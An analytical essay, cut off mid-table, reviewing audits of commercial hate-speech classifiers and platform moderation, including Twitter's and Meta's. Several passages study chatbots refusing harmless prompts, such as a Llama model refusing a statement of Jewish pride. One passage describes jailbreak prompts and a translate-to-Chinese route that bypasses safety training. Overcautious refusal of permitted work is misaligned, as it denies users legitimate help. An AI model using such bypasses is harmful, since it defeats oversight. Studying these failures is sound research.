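*Lost in Moderation* audited five moderation services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective.

The audit used four public English datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen consists largely of statements generated by a language model, many of them hateful without using a slur. About half of the texts in each test were hateful. The table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, apparently at a threshold of 0.5 for every service.

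| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

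OpenAI's false negative rate of 33% on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of those texts were hateful, so the two error rates in the table would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the audit reports 70.3%. At that accuracy, the service would have missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

Amazon's and OpenAI's services did best overall, but none of the five did well on everything. All five flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Google's service caught nearly all the hate in Civil Comments, but only by flagging more than half of the harmless comments as well.

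Some of these differences come from the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen but wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless ones, which suggests that the threshold of 0.5 was too high for this material. Perspective was slightly better than Amazon at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.79. At the chosen threshold, however, Amazon classified 70% of the texts correctly and Perspective 62%, so a customer who compared only accuracy would pick the service that ranks texts less well.

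### Differences between groups

The auditors used pinned AUC to compare results for texts about eight groups. They balanced the hateful and harmless texts within each group, which removes much of that measure's known weakness. Across the services, results were generally best for texts about women and worst for texts about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people.

This pattern didn't hold for every service. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's pinned AUC was highest for disabled people, at 0.93, and lowest for women, at 0.82. Google's was 0.76 for women but 0.41 for disabled people, which is worse than guessing. Google's service also flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

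Most services often missed hate aimed at disabled people, and several, particularly Microsoft's, did poorly at detecting hate aimed at Asian and Latino people.

The auditors then swapped identity terms in two sets of sentences, using 34 pairs of words. Each pair matched a term for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding majority group. This gave 25,738 pairs of sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from real HateXplain posts. For each pair they calculated:

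Token-swap score = score with the majority group's term − score with the marginalised group's term

A negative result means that the service treated the marginalised group's term as more hateful. The average for "gay" was −0.24. If a harmless sentence scored 0.30 with the majority group's term, a shift of that size would raise the score to 0.54, above a threshold of 0.5. The average for the broader LGBTQ+ label was only −0.05, so a test that used only that label would have missed most of the problem.

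LGBTQIA+ terms raised the scores of every service in both sets of sentences. The effects were small for terms for women and Black people, and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than their white counterparts. These lower scores are consistent with the missed hate against Latino people, since a service that gives less weight to a group's name may also miss more attacks on that group. OpenAI's service had the smallest shifts overall. Amazon's had the largest, for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared when the rest of the sentence was hateful.

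The swap tests and the error rates sometimes gave conflicting results. Google's service had very high false positive rates for texts about Muslims, but swapping in Muslim identity terms barely changed its scores. The auditors suggest that it may have been reacting to related words such as "Islam". The swap tests can't confirm or rule out bias against disabled people, because the templates don't mention them and few of the HateXplain posts do.

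### Finding the words behind a decision

The auditors used SHAP to see which words led to errors. This method divides a model's score among the words of a text, using Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings according to what each player contributes. SHAP masks different combinations of words and records the model's score each time. A word's value is the average change in the score when that word is revealed.

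Take an invented two-word text, "gay, awesome". Suppose the service gives these scores:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| "gay" | 0.55 |
| "awesome" | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.45 |

Revealing "gay" first adds 0.50 and revealing it second adds 0.40, so its value is the average, 0.45. Revealing "awesome" first adds nothing and revealing it second subtracts 0.10, so its value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the score for the full text and the score with everything masked. The number of combinations doubles with each extra word, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Even so, the auditors needed more than a million queries, and they analysed only texts that the services had misclassified.

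Identity terms were among the words that contributed most to wrongful flags. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the top five were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Google's, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. Amazon's service flagged a harmless statement that Jews face more discrimination than any other religious group in the United States. The words "Jews" and "discriminated" raised its score. In hateful text that the services missed, positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often lowered the score.

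SHAP shows how a score changes when parts of a text are masked, but users don't write text full of masks, and the service may handle such text oddly. The evidence about identity terms is stronger because the swaps, which use complete sentences, agree with the SHAP results for words such as "gay".

### Implicit hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

The services failed most consistently on implicit hate. One ToxiGen text claims that a person's worth depends on how much melanin their skin has, which is plainly racist but contains no slur and names no group. If OpenAI's rate is corrected, four of the five services missed more than half of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. The auditors conclude that the services were especially likely to miss implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ and disabled people.

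They also read a sample of 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses and sorted them by type. The table shows each type's share of a service's errors.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags: neutral text with an identity term | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Wrongful flags: description of discrimination or similar | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
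| Wrongful flags: counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Wrongful flags: reclaimed language | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Misses: implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| Misses: group named by an unusual term | 15% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

*Lost in Moderation* concludes that the services over-moderate counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. These shares show only that such errors occur, not how often, because nobody counted the harmless examples of each type that the services left alone. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed language, for instance, doesn't mean that it handles reclaimed slurs well. It wrongly flagged most of the ones in HateCheck, and the paper's coders put 23% of its wrongful flags in a separate category for slurs.

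The coders also disagreed with some of the labels. They thought 7% to 12% of the apparent misses weren't hateful, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%. For Perspective and OpenAI, they thought at least a tenth of the apparent wrongful flags were hateful. The services' actual error rates on these datasets may therefore be somewhat lower than the published ones.

### What has changed since 2024

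Two of the five services no longer match what the auditors tested, or soon won't. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and will close the service at the end of the year, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to check an old Perspective result by rerunning the same text.

OpenAI has retired the moderation model that was current during the audit. Becker and colleagues tested a version of its replacement, omni-moderation, dated September 26, 2024, which was more than five weeks after the auditors sent their last queries. The old and new models had the same F1, 0.838, on one set of human-labelled texts. F1 is an overall score, so this result does not show whether OpenAI reduced the shifts for identity terms.

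### The HateBench replication

Becker and colleagues ran that comparison while replicating HateBench, an audit of how well classifiers detect hate written by language models. The comparison produced the count mentioned earlier, in which Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. Only 15% of its flags for this group were correct, compared with 77% across all groups.

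Becker and colleagues generated the test texts by giving nine language models six short prompts about each of 34 groups. Three prompts asked for something good, positive or neutral, such as "Say something good about" the group, and three asked for something toxic, harmful or negative. They ran each prompt three times alone and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to defeat a model's safety training. This gave 16,524 replies, and 10,953 remained after they discarded refusals.

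The count is too high for these texts, since only 314 of the remaining replies were about gay people. The original HateBench set, which Becker and colleagues also tested, averages about 230 texts per group. Becker and colleagues don't explain where the extra texts came from.

Their explanation for the wrongful flags is also incomplete. They blame the thresholds, which they set to give each classifier its best F1. But a classifier's threshold applies to every group, and they report a drastic change only for texts about gay people, on which all but one of the classifiers did badly. A mistake in assembling or labelling that group's texts would explain this at least as well. The token-swap result for "gay" in *Lost in Moderation* is much better evidence that commercial services overreact to the word.

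The replication also shows how an automatic labeller can distort a comparison between groups. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label the new texts. When they checked it against human labels on the original set, its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but about 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. Most of its errors came from labelling harmless texts as hateful. A classifier that judged every text correctly would therefore appear to miss more hate against Asian and Black people than against Christians.

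The labels may also have been biased towards OpenAI's classifier. On the new texts, omni-moderation's F1 rose to 0.891, well ahead of every other classifier. Becker and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenAI built both omni-moderation and the model that labelled the texts.

### Whether hearing the speaker helps

All of these tests use written text. To moderate a voice chat, a platform can transcribe the speech and run a text classifier on the transcript, but this discards the tone of voice, which may show that an insult is a joke. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested whether giving a classifier the audio reduces wrongful flags on speech that mentions a group. Using audio is a possible remedy for errors that text-only services make, though they did not audit a commercial service.

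They took 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox, a public dataset of speech, and labelled each one for toxicity and for any groups mentioned. They then compared four classifiers:

- ETOX, a list of toxic words applied to the transcript.
- Detoxify, a neural network trained on text and applied to the transcript.
- MuTox, a neural network trained on speech and text, which received both the audio and the transcript.
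- MuTox-ASR, a version of MuTox that received only the transcript.

The comparison between the two versions of MuTox is the most informative, because they differ mainly in whether the classifier receives the audio. MuTox-ASR, the version without audio, had a higher false positive rate for clips that mentioned a group than for other clips, while the version with audio had a lower rate for clips that mentioned a group than for other clips. MuTox-ASR also wrongly flagged clips mentioning Muslims more often than clips mentioning no group, while the version with audio wrongly flagged no clips mentioning Muslims.

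Transcription errors weren't the main cause. About a fifth of the transcripts contained mistakes, but correcting them hardly changed the false positive rate for clips that mentioned groups.

The benefit of audio is less certain than this suggests. Detoxify, which did not use the audio, also had a low false positive rate that fell further when a clip mentioned a group. MuTox with audio had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers but higher precision than MuTox-ASR, so it must have missed more toxic clips than MuTox-ASR did. Some of its advantage may come from flagging fewer clips. It still wrongly flagged clips that mentioned Black people, and especially white people, more often than clips that mentioned no group. The study describes itself as exploratory and includes no significance tests.

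The clips last only two to eight seconds. Even after hearing the speakers' voices, the three annotators for each language initially agreed unanimously on the toxicity of just 66% of the clips.

### When the chatbot itself refuses

A chatbot may withhold an answer because a separate classifier blocks the prompt or the reply, or because it has been trained to refuse. The classifier flags text by comparing a score to a threshold, so the operator can move the threshold or send the case to a reviewer, but a trained refusal is generated text and has no such threshold. A refusal can also be partial, as when the chatbot does the task but adds a lecture, so an auditor needs a person or another language model to decide which replies count as refusals.

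The errors also differ, because a chatbot can respond safely to a hateful prompt without refusing it, for example by disputing its claim, whereas a classifier that doesn't flag the prompt has missed it. An audit of refusals therefore has to measure both how often the chatbot refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives harmful answers to hateful ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured refusal and compliance in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This has an advantage over testing a commercial chatbot, where an outsider may not know whether the model or a separate filter blocked the answer. Two other language models classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer.

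How often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones, so a high refusal rate is no evidence that a model is safe. On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless ones and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% of the harmless ones and gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.8% and 0.2%), and Airavata, a model developed for India, had high rates of both (40.7% and 11.7%).

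To compare groups, Al Hasan and Biswas used about 251,000 ToxiGen texts as prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless texts overall, but 16.3% of the harmless texts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, once refused to respond to a statement of pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. The two models used as judges agreed closely on refusals, so these gaps probably don't depend on the choice of judge.

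Al Hasan and Biswas's results give little support for their further conclusion that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Only Airavata had a clearly higher rate of harmful answers to hateful prompts about mental disability than to those about every other group. Its rate was 9.0% for mental disability and at most 5.7% for any other group. No model had its highest rate for physical disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate, 0.05%, for mental disability, compared with 0.59% for Jewish people.

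Most of the other gaps between groups are too small to trust, because the two judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of harmful answers was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. That difference is several times as large as any gap between groups for this model.

### Refusing to clean up hate speech

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine language models to rewrite hateful or offensive texts from three English datasets, removing the toxicity but keeping the original meaning. They counted every refusal as an error, along with replies that added moral advice, because the request is harmless even though the text isn't. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset.

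They measured bias by comparing each category's share of the refusals with its share of the texts:

Bias ratio = share of refusals that concern the category / share of texts that concern the category

If each text belongs to one category, a category's ratio equals its refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. With an overall rate of 10%, a ratio of 1.63 would mean the models refused 16.3% of the texts in that category. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.99 for disability and 0.81 for gender and sex.

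These ratios could reflect the severity of the abuse rather than the group it targets. The refused texts were generally more toxic than average, so harsher attacks on nationalities than on women in the datasets would make the ratios differ even if the models ignored the target. An identity-swap test on the same texts would help separate the two explanations. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the categories and judged the refusals, although it agreed reasonably well with two people on a sample of 200 replies.

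Refusal rates also varied with the language of the text. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues used this difference to reduce refusals by translating English texts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translating them back. Refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The researchers suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because safety training focuses on English and the models often fail to recognise hate in Chinese. If so, the method bypasses a model's safety training without making its judgement fairer.

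### What outsiders can't see

Public datasets become outdated, and companies can train on them. Jigsaw built its public version of Civil Comments from a comment platform that shut down in 2017. The company reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own held-back data. *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective scored 0.97 on Civil Comments but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Amazon's service also scored 0.97 on Civil Comments. These two Civil Comments scores are weak evidence of how well either service handles newer slang.

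Even the texts in a new dataset may differ from a customer's. Becker and colleagues found that Perspective's F1 was 0.82 on text written by language models but 0.48 on posts written by people.

Auditors also don't know the threshold, because each customer sets its own. *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective's documentation gave some guidance on choosing one, while most of the other services left it to the customer. Google's documentation warned customers not to rely on its scores for accuracy. An auditor can report results at several thresholds, but can't tell which results apply to a particular website.

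Companies may also change a model without telling anyone. Becker and colleagues couldn't determine whether Perspective's model had changed since the original HateBench study. *Lost in Moderation* ran its main tests twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results, which suggests that the services' behavior was stable over that period. OpenAI lets customers request a dated version of its moderation model, so researchers can repeat a test on the same version while it remains available.

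The most serious gap in outside audits is the lack of real traffic. Half of the comments in the Civil Comments test were hateful, and Amazon's error rates give a precision of 92% on that mix. If only 1% of a website's comments were hateful, the same error rates would give a precision of 11%, so about eight out of nine flags would be wrong. The error rates would probably differ, because most ordinary comments are easier to classify than those in a test set. Outsiders also can't see how often each group appears in a site's comments, or whether a person reviews flagged comments before the site removes them.

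Larger audits wouldn't fill these gaps, and they are slow. Perspective allowed only one query per second, and the SHAP analyses of that service and Microsoft's took two weeks of continuous requests. Stopping a test once the evidence is strong enough can reduce the number of queries, but the results still cover only the texts that the auditor chose to send.

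## Audits inside platforms and errors seen in deployment

Unlike outside auditors, platforms have access to their traffic, the scores their models gave it and the thresholds in use. They rarely publish what they learn from this data about particular groups. Twitter did in October 2022, with *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022), an audit of a model that the company was running on every tweet it identified as English.

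The model scored tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning content that might hurt someone but didn't break Twitter's rules. When a tweet scored above a threshold, Twitter stopped recommending it to people who didn't follow its author. Twitter also used the scores to rank replies and to ask people to reconsider a tweet before posting it. It didn't use this model to remove anything, so a false positive reduced the author's audience, possibly without the author ever finding out.

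### Finding over-penalised words without knowing who wrote them

Audits usually start with a list of groups or identity terms, so they find only the problems that someone thought to look for. Twitter also lacked good data on its users' demographics, and Yee and colleagues were wary of inferring race or gender because doing so risked stereotyping and misuse. They instead started with the model's mistakes and looked for the words associated with them.

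Yee and colleagues took tweets from April to August 2021 that annotators had already labelled. Five people had judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. The researchers compared each label with the model's decision at the threshold used in deployment and marked the false positives. Then they trained a second, much simpler model to predict from a tweet's words alone whether it was a false positive. A word with a high weight in this second model is typical of tweets the first model wrongly flagged. They sorted the 350 highest-weighted words out of 6,313 by hand.

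As expected, the 350 words included identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf". Some of these, including "girl" and "Islam", were missing from the list that Jigsaw's researchers had used. The 350 words also included countries ("Palestine", "Ethiopia"), swear words that people use for emphasis, and many political terms, such as "Trump", "Republican", "Biden" and "liberal".

The method excluded any word that appeared in fewer than one in 5,000 tweets, so a small group's slang couldn't appear on the list however often the model penalised it. Yee and colleagues warn that their approach finds widespread problems but can miss serious harm to smaller groups.

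### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

The audit is often useful as evidence that a live system penalised reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, but its evidence on these two points is weak. The "reclaimed speech" category consists of the n-word and words such as "bitch", "fat", "hoe" and "slut". The category for potential counter-speech contains two words, "racist" and "privileged". Yee and colleagues sorted words rather than tweets, so the list doesn't show how many of the wrongly flagged tweets used a slur in a reclaimed way or answered someone else's abuse. A harmless complaint about a "bitch of a week" would move that word up the list just as a reclaimed use would.

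In the data for the second part of the audit, annotators had labelled 67% of the 1,001 tweets containing "racist" as abusive, the highest share for any of the 33 words tested. The share was 27% for the n-word and 17% for "gay". The annotators' categories included claims that someone is morally inferior, so they may have counted calling a person racist as abuse, even in a reply to a racist tweet. If so, the audit would have counted some flagged counter-speech as correct decisions and understated how often counter-speech was wrongly flagged.

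### Ranking the words and retraining the model

Yee and colleagues used the three AUCs that Borkan and colleagues had devised to measure how severe the problem was for each word, on tweets from February to May 2022. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless tweets containing the word often score higher than abusive tweets without it. Yee's team summarised the differences between words with the gap between the best and worst word, and with the standard deviation across words, corrected for sampling noise.

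The gap was 0.317 for the BPSN AUC, which reflects over-flagging, and 0.110 for the BNSP AUC, which reflects missed abuse. The words therefore differed far more in over-flagging than in missed abuse. The position of any one word is less certain because some were rare. The test data contained 79 tweets with "privileged" and 165 with "lesbian".

Part of the cause was how Twitter collected its training data. About 387,000 tweets came from a random sample weighted by views, and annotators labelled 2% of them abusive. Another 128,000 were tweets that the current model had scored highly or that users seemed likely to report, and 30% of those were abusive. The second sample made certain words look more abusive than they are in ordinary use.

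Yee and colleagues tried to correct this by adding randomly chosen tweets that contained the affected words to the training data and retraining the model. For each word, they added half as many tweets as there were harmless examples already, about 46,000 in all. They left political and sexual terms for later work.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC: gap between best and worst word | 0.317 | 0.264 |
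| BPSN AUC: standard deviation across words | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| BNSP AUC: gap between best and worst word | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Subgroup AUC: gap between best and worst word | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| AUC on a random sample of tweets | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, same sample | 0.657 | 0.645 |

Yee and colleagues conclude that the retrained model was better, but they also describe its gains in fairness as minimal, which is closer to the evidence. The gap between the extremes narrowed, but the typical spread in the BPSN AUC hardly changed, and the measure got worse for some words. They could not calculate confidence intervals for the summary figures. The small losses in overall performance were within sampling error.

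Yee and colleagues also looked into why the repair helped some words and not others. They checked several factors, including how many tweets they had added and what share of those were abusive, and found no significant correlation.

The average effect may have been so small because the training data changed little. Annotators labelled about 18% of the added tweets abusive, compared with about 27% of the test tweets containing the 33 words. Twitter had sampled the test data in the same way as the original training data. If the two had a similar mix, the additions would have lowered the abusive share of training tweets containing those words only from 27% to about 25%.

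The audit does not show how often Twitter wrongly limited harmless tweets from any group of people. It reports AUCs by word but no false positive rates at the live threshold, and it has no information about who wrote the tweets.

### Facebook's race-blind rules

Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, has published nothing comparable. Most public knowledge of its internal research on race comes from leaks.

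In 2017 ProPublica published slides used to train Facebook's moderators. They showed that the company's hate speech rules protected characteristics such as race and sex, regardless of which race or sex was attacked. The rules protected "white men" because race and sex were both protected characteristics, but they didn't protect "black children", because age was not a protected characteristic.

In July 2020 NBC News reported that, a year earlier, Facebook employees had studied proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. They found that under these rules the system was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of US users whose activity suggested they were Black than those of users who seemed to be white. Employees told NBC that managers ordered the researchers to stop and to keep the results to themselves. Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the rules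 and didn't let the researchers test it. Facebook said the researchers' method was flawed.

The Washington Post published more documents in November 2021. One, from April 2020, estimated that about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of expressions of contempt, disgust or inferiority about white people and men, although the period it covered was unclear. Facebook had also prevented its systems from automatically deleting many slurs, because the systems couldn't distinguish hostile uses from friendly ones. They could delete "men are pigs" within moments while a racist slur stayed up until someone reported it. The Post had reported in December 2020 that Facebook had stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, although these still broke its rules. The change meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

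Much of this dispute was about the rules, so better classifiers would not have settled it. Deleting "men are pigs" was correct under Facebook's policy, but employees who objected thought the policy ignored who suffers most from hate speech. However, if automated systems catch most insults aimed at men but few of the slurs aimed at Black people, the problem is in the classifiers, whose recall is unequal between target groups even though no rule mentions a particular race.

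### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

A clearer case of unequal error came from a review that Meta commissioned. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, had recommended it. BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, examined how Meta enforced its rules during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021 and published its report in September 2022.

BSR found that Meta had over-enforced its rules on Arabic content more than on Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating Arabic posts at significantly higher rates than Hebrew ones. Meta under-enforced its rules more on Hebrew content. BSR attributed this largely to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

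BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects, partly because its training labels came from reviewers who often didn't know the dialect and had made mistakes. Meta also sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. In one incident, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US sanctions list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, and Instagram then hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, from search results.

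BSR found no evidence of intentional bias against either group, but it did find several instances of unintentional bias. It concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and their right to non-discrimination. Because BSR had access to internal data, its findings are stronger evidence than a count of removed posts. However, its public report gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how large the disparities were or check whether they have since shrunk.

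### The 77% figure

EFF cites a leaked finding that Facebook's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Politico reported the figure in October 2021 from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed.

The figure almost certainly means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, which is a precision of 23%. The wording could also describe a false positive rate, but then Facebook would have been deleting more than three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts, and little Arabic would have been left on the site.

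That figure is very poor, and it shows that the system made a great many mistakes in Arabic. It doesn't measure the risk that the system would delete a harmless Arabic post. It also comes without an equivalent figure for English or Hebrew, where precision may also have been low because terrorist content is rare. Showing that Arabic speakers fared worse than others therefore requires a comparison, such as BSR's.

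### Meta's move to language models

Since then Meta has begun to replace its older classifiers and its human reviewers with large language models. In spring 2025 the company reported that these models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas, according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). It was also using them to take posts out of the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. This saves reviewers' time, but if a model clears one kind of abuse by mistake with high confidence, no reviewer will see those posts.

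In March, Meta (2026) announced a much larger rollout of systems that it said would work in the languages of 98% of people online. Previous coverage was around 80 languages. The early results covered scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. For solicitation, the new systems caught twice as much violating content as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcement included no results for hate speech or harassment.

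By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) takes these figures from the Financial Times. Meta's main evidence for the change is that its models make an average of 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

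An average can improve while some users fare worse. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 of them in widely spoken languages and 100 in less common ones. If the models make 720 and 150, total mistakes fall 13% to 870, but mistakes in the less common languages rise by half. The published figure also doesn't separate wrongful removals from missed abuse.

Meta has not broken down the 13% or the 10% by language or group. It lists fairness among the things it evaluates before deploying a model, but gives no fairness results. Its regular reports organize enforcement data by policy area rather than by language or group. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples posts in multiple languages to produce one global estimate. EU law separately requires some accuracy figures by language.

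Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts all removals for breaking its policies at less than 1% of content. The two figures are compatible with about one removal in ten being a mistake. Meta also disclosed that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, but it did not indicate whose posts were affected.

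Meta's tests could also miss biases that its models share with its reviewers, because Meta compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and counts any shared mistake as correct. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The company had been using Google's Gemini and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so it would have to repeat any error-rate measurements it made on Gemini.

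### Employees' objections and Meta's reply

Some Meta employees think the company is rolling out AI moderation too fast. One insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said that the models still remove or hide harmless content and that there is too little oversight. Others said that Meta doesn't measure the models' performance adequately, which the company denies.

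In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that wrongful removals have become harder to reverse. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone, that claims of enforcement based on politics or advocacy are baseless, and that users can appeal. It also repeated the 13% and 10% figures.

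Meta's and the employees' accounts could both be right, as the example of the 870 mistakes shows. Meta is describing an average, and the employees are describing particular languages and difficult cases. The employees' accounts are a reason to measure performance by language, but they can't replace that measurement because they are anonymous and include no error rates.

The two sides do conflict over appeals. In March, Meta promised that people would make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal only to more AI. This matters for measurement as well as for users, because successful appeals are one of the few ways a platform learns about its false positives, and a model that reviews appeals may repeat the original mistake.

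### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board has been cautiously positive. In the week after the March announcement, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, listed the possible benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Language models could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and find violations on a scale that people can't match. They could also spare reviewers some of the worst material and improve moderation in languages with little training data.

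The co-chairs were also worried about bias and about hallucination, in which a model makes things up. They noted that AI systems struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and questioned whether safeguards could keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They asked Meta for regular audits based on actual performance, and urged it to publish test results for the models across cultures and conflict zones. Such results would help show whether the disparities BSR described have persisted.

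On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened a research project on the use of language models in moderation, which will lead to guidance for the whole industry. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comments on how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how they perform in languages with little data, and how to audit them. Unlike most researchers, the Board has had early access to Meta's new system. That access is confidential, so how useful the report is for studying bias will depend on how much data Meta lets the Board publish.

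### Election cases in Brazil and the United States

Several disputes in autumn 2026 were about whether Meta's systems had treated one political side worse. On October 10 the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited automatic translations that had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into ones calling him a future president.

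According to Wallace, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo then reported on internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and also complained of unfair treatment. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that differences between the two candidates' errors undermined Meta's explanation. Lula won the runoff, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

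In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes on October 17, at the height of a national day of action. A Meta spokesman at first said that an unusual amount of activity, such as posts, shares or comments, had triggered the suspension. A day later, the same spokesman instead blamed a security system that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves an abuse classifier, nor does a bad translation. These cases are evidence of errors in Meta's automation, but they provide little information about how its models classify abuse.

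The prosecutors' argument in Brazil is also weaker than it seems. A technical fault can easily affect one candidate more than another, for example if a sudden surge in sharing triggers it, so unequal errors can have an innocent cause. Even if Meta meant no harm, the errors would still be unequal, and one campaign would still have lost its audience.

### Why unequal removals don't prove unequal errors

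Complaints like these usually begin by noting that one side lost more posts or accounts than the other. For example, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise could mean that Meta made more mistakes, that more accounts broke the rules, or that more people had heard of the group and reported their cases to it.

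The share of a group's posts that a platform removes depends on how much abuse the group posts as well as on the platform's errors:

Removal rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Here are three invented groups that each write 100,000 posts:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
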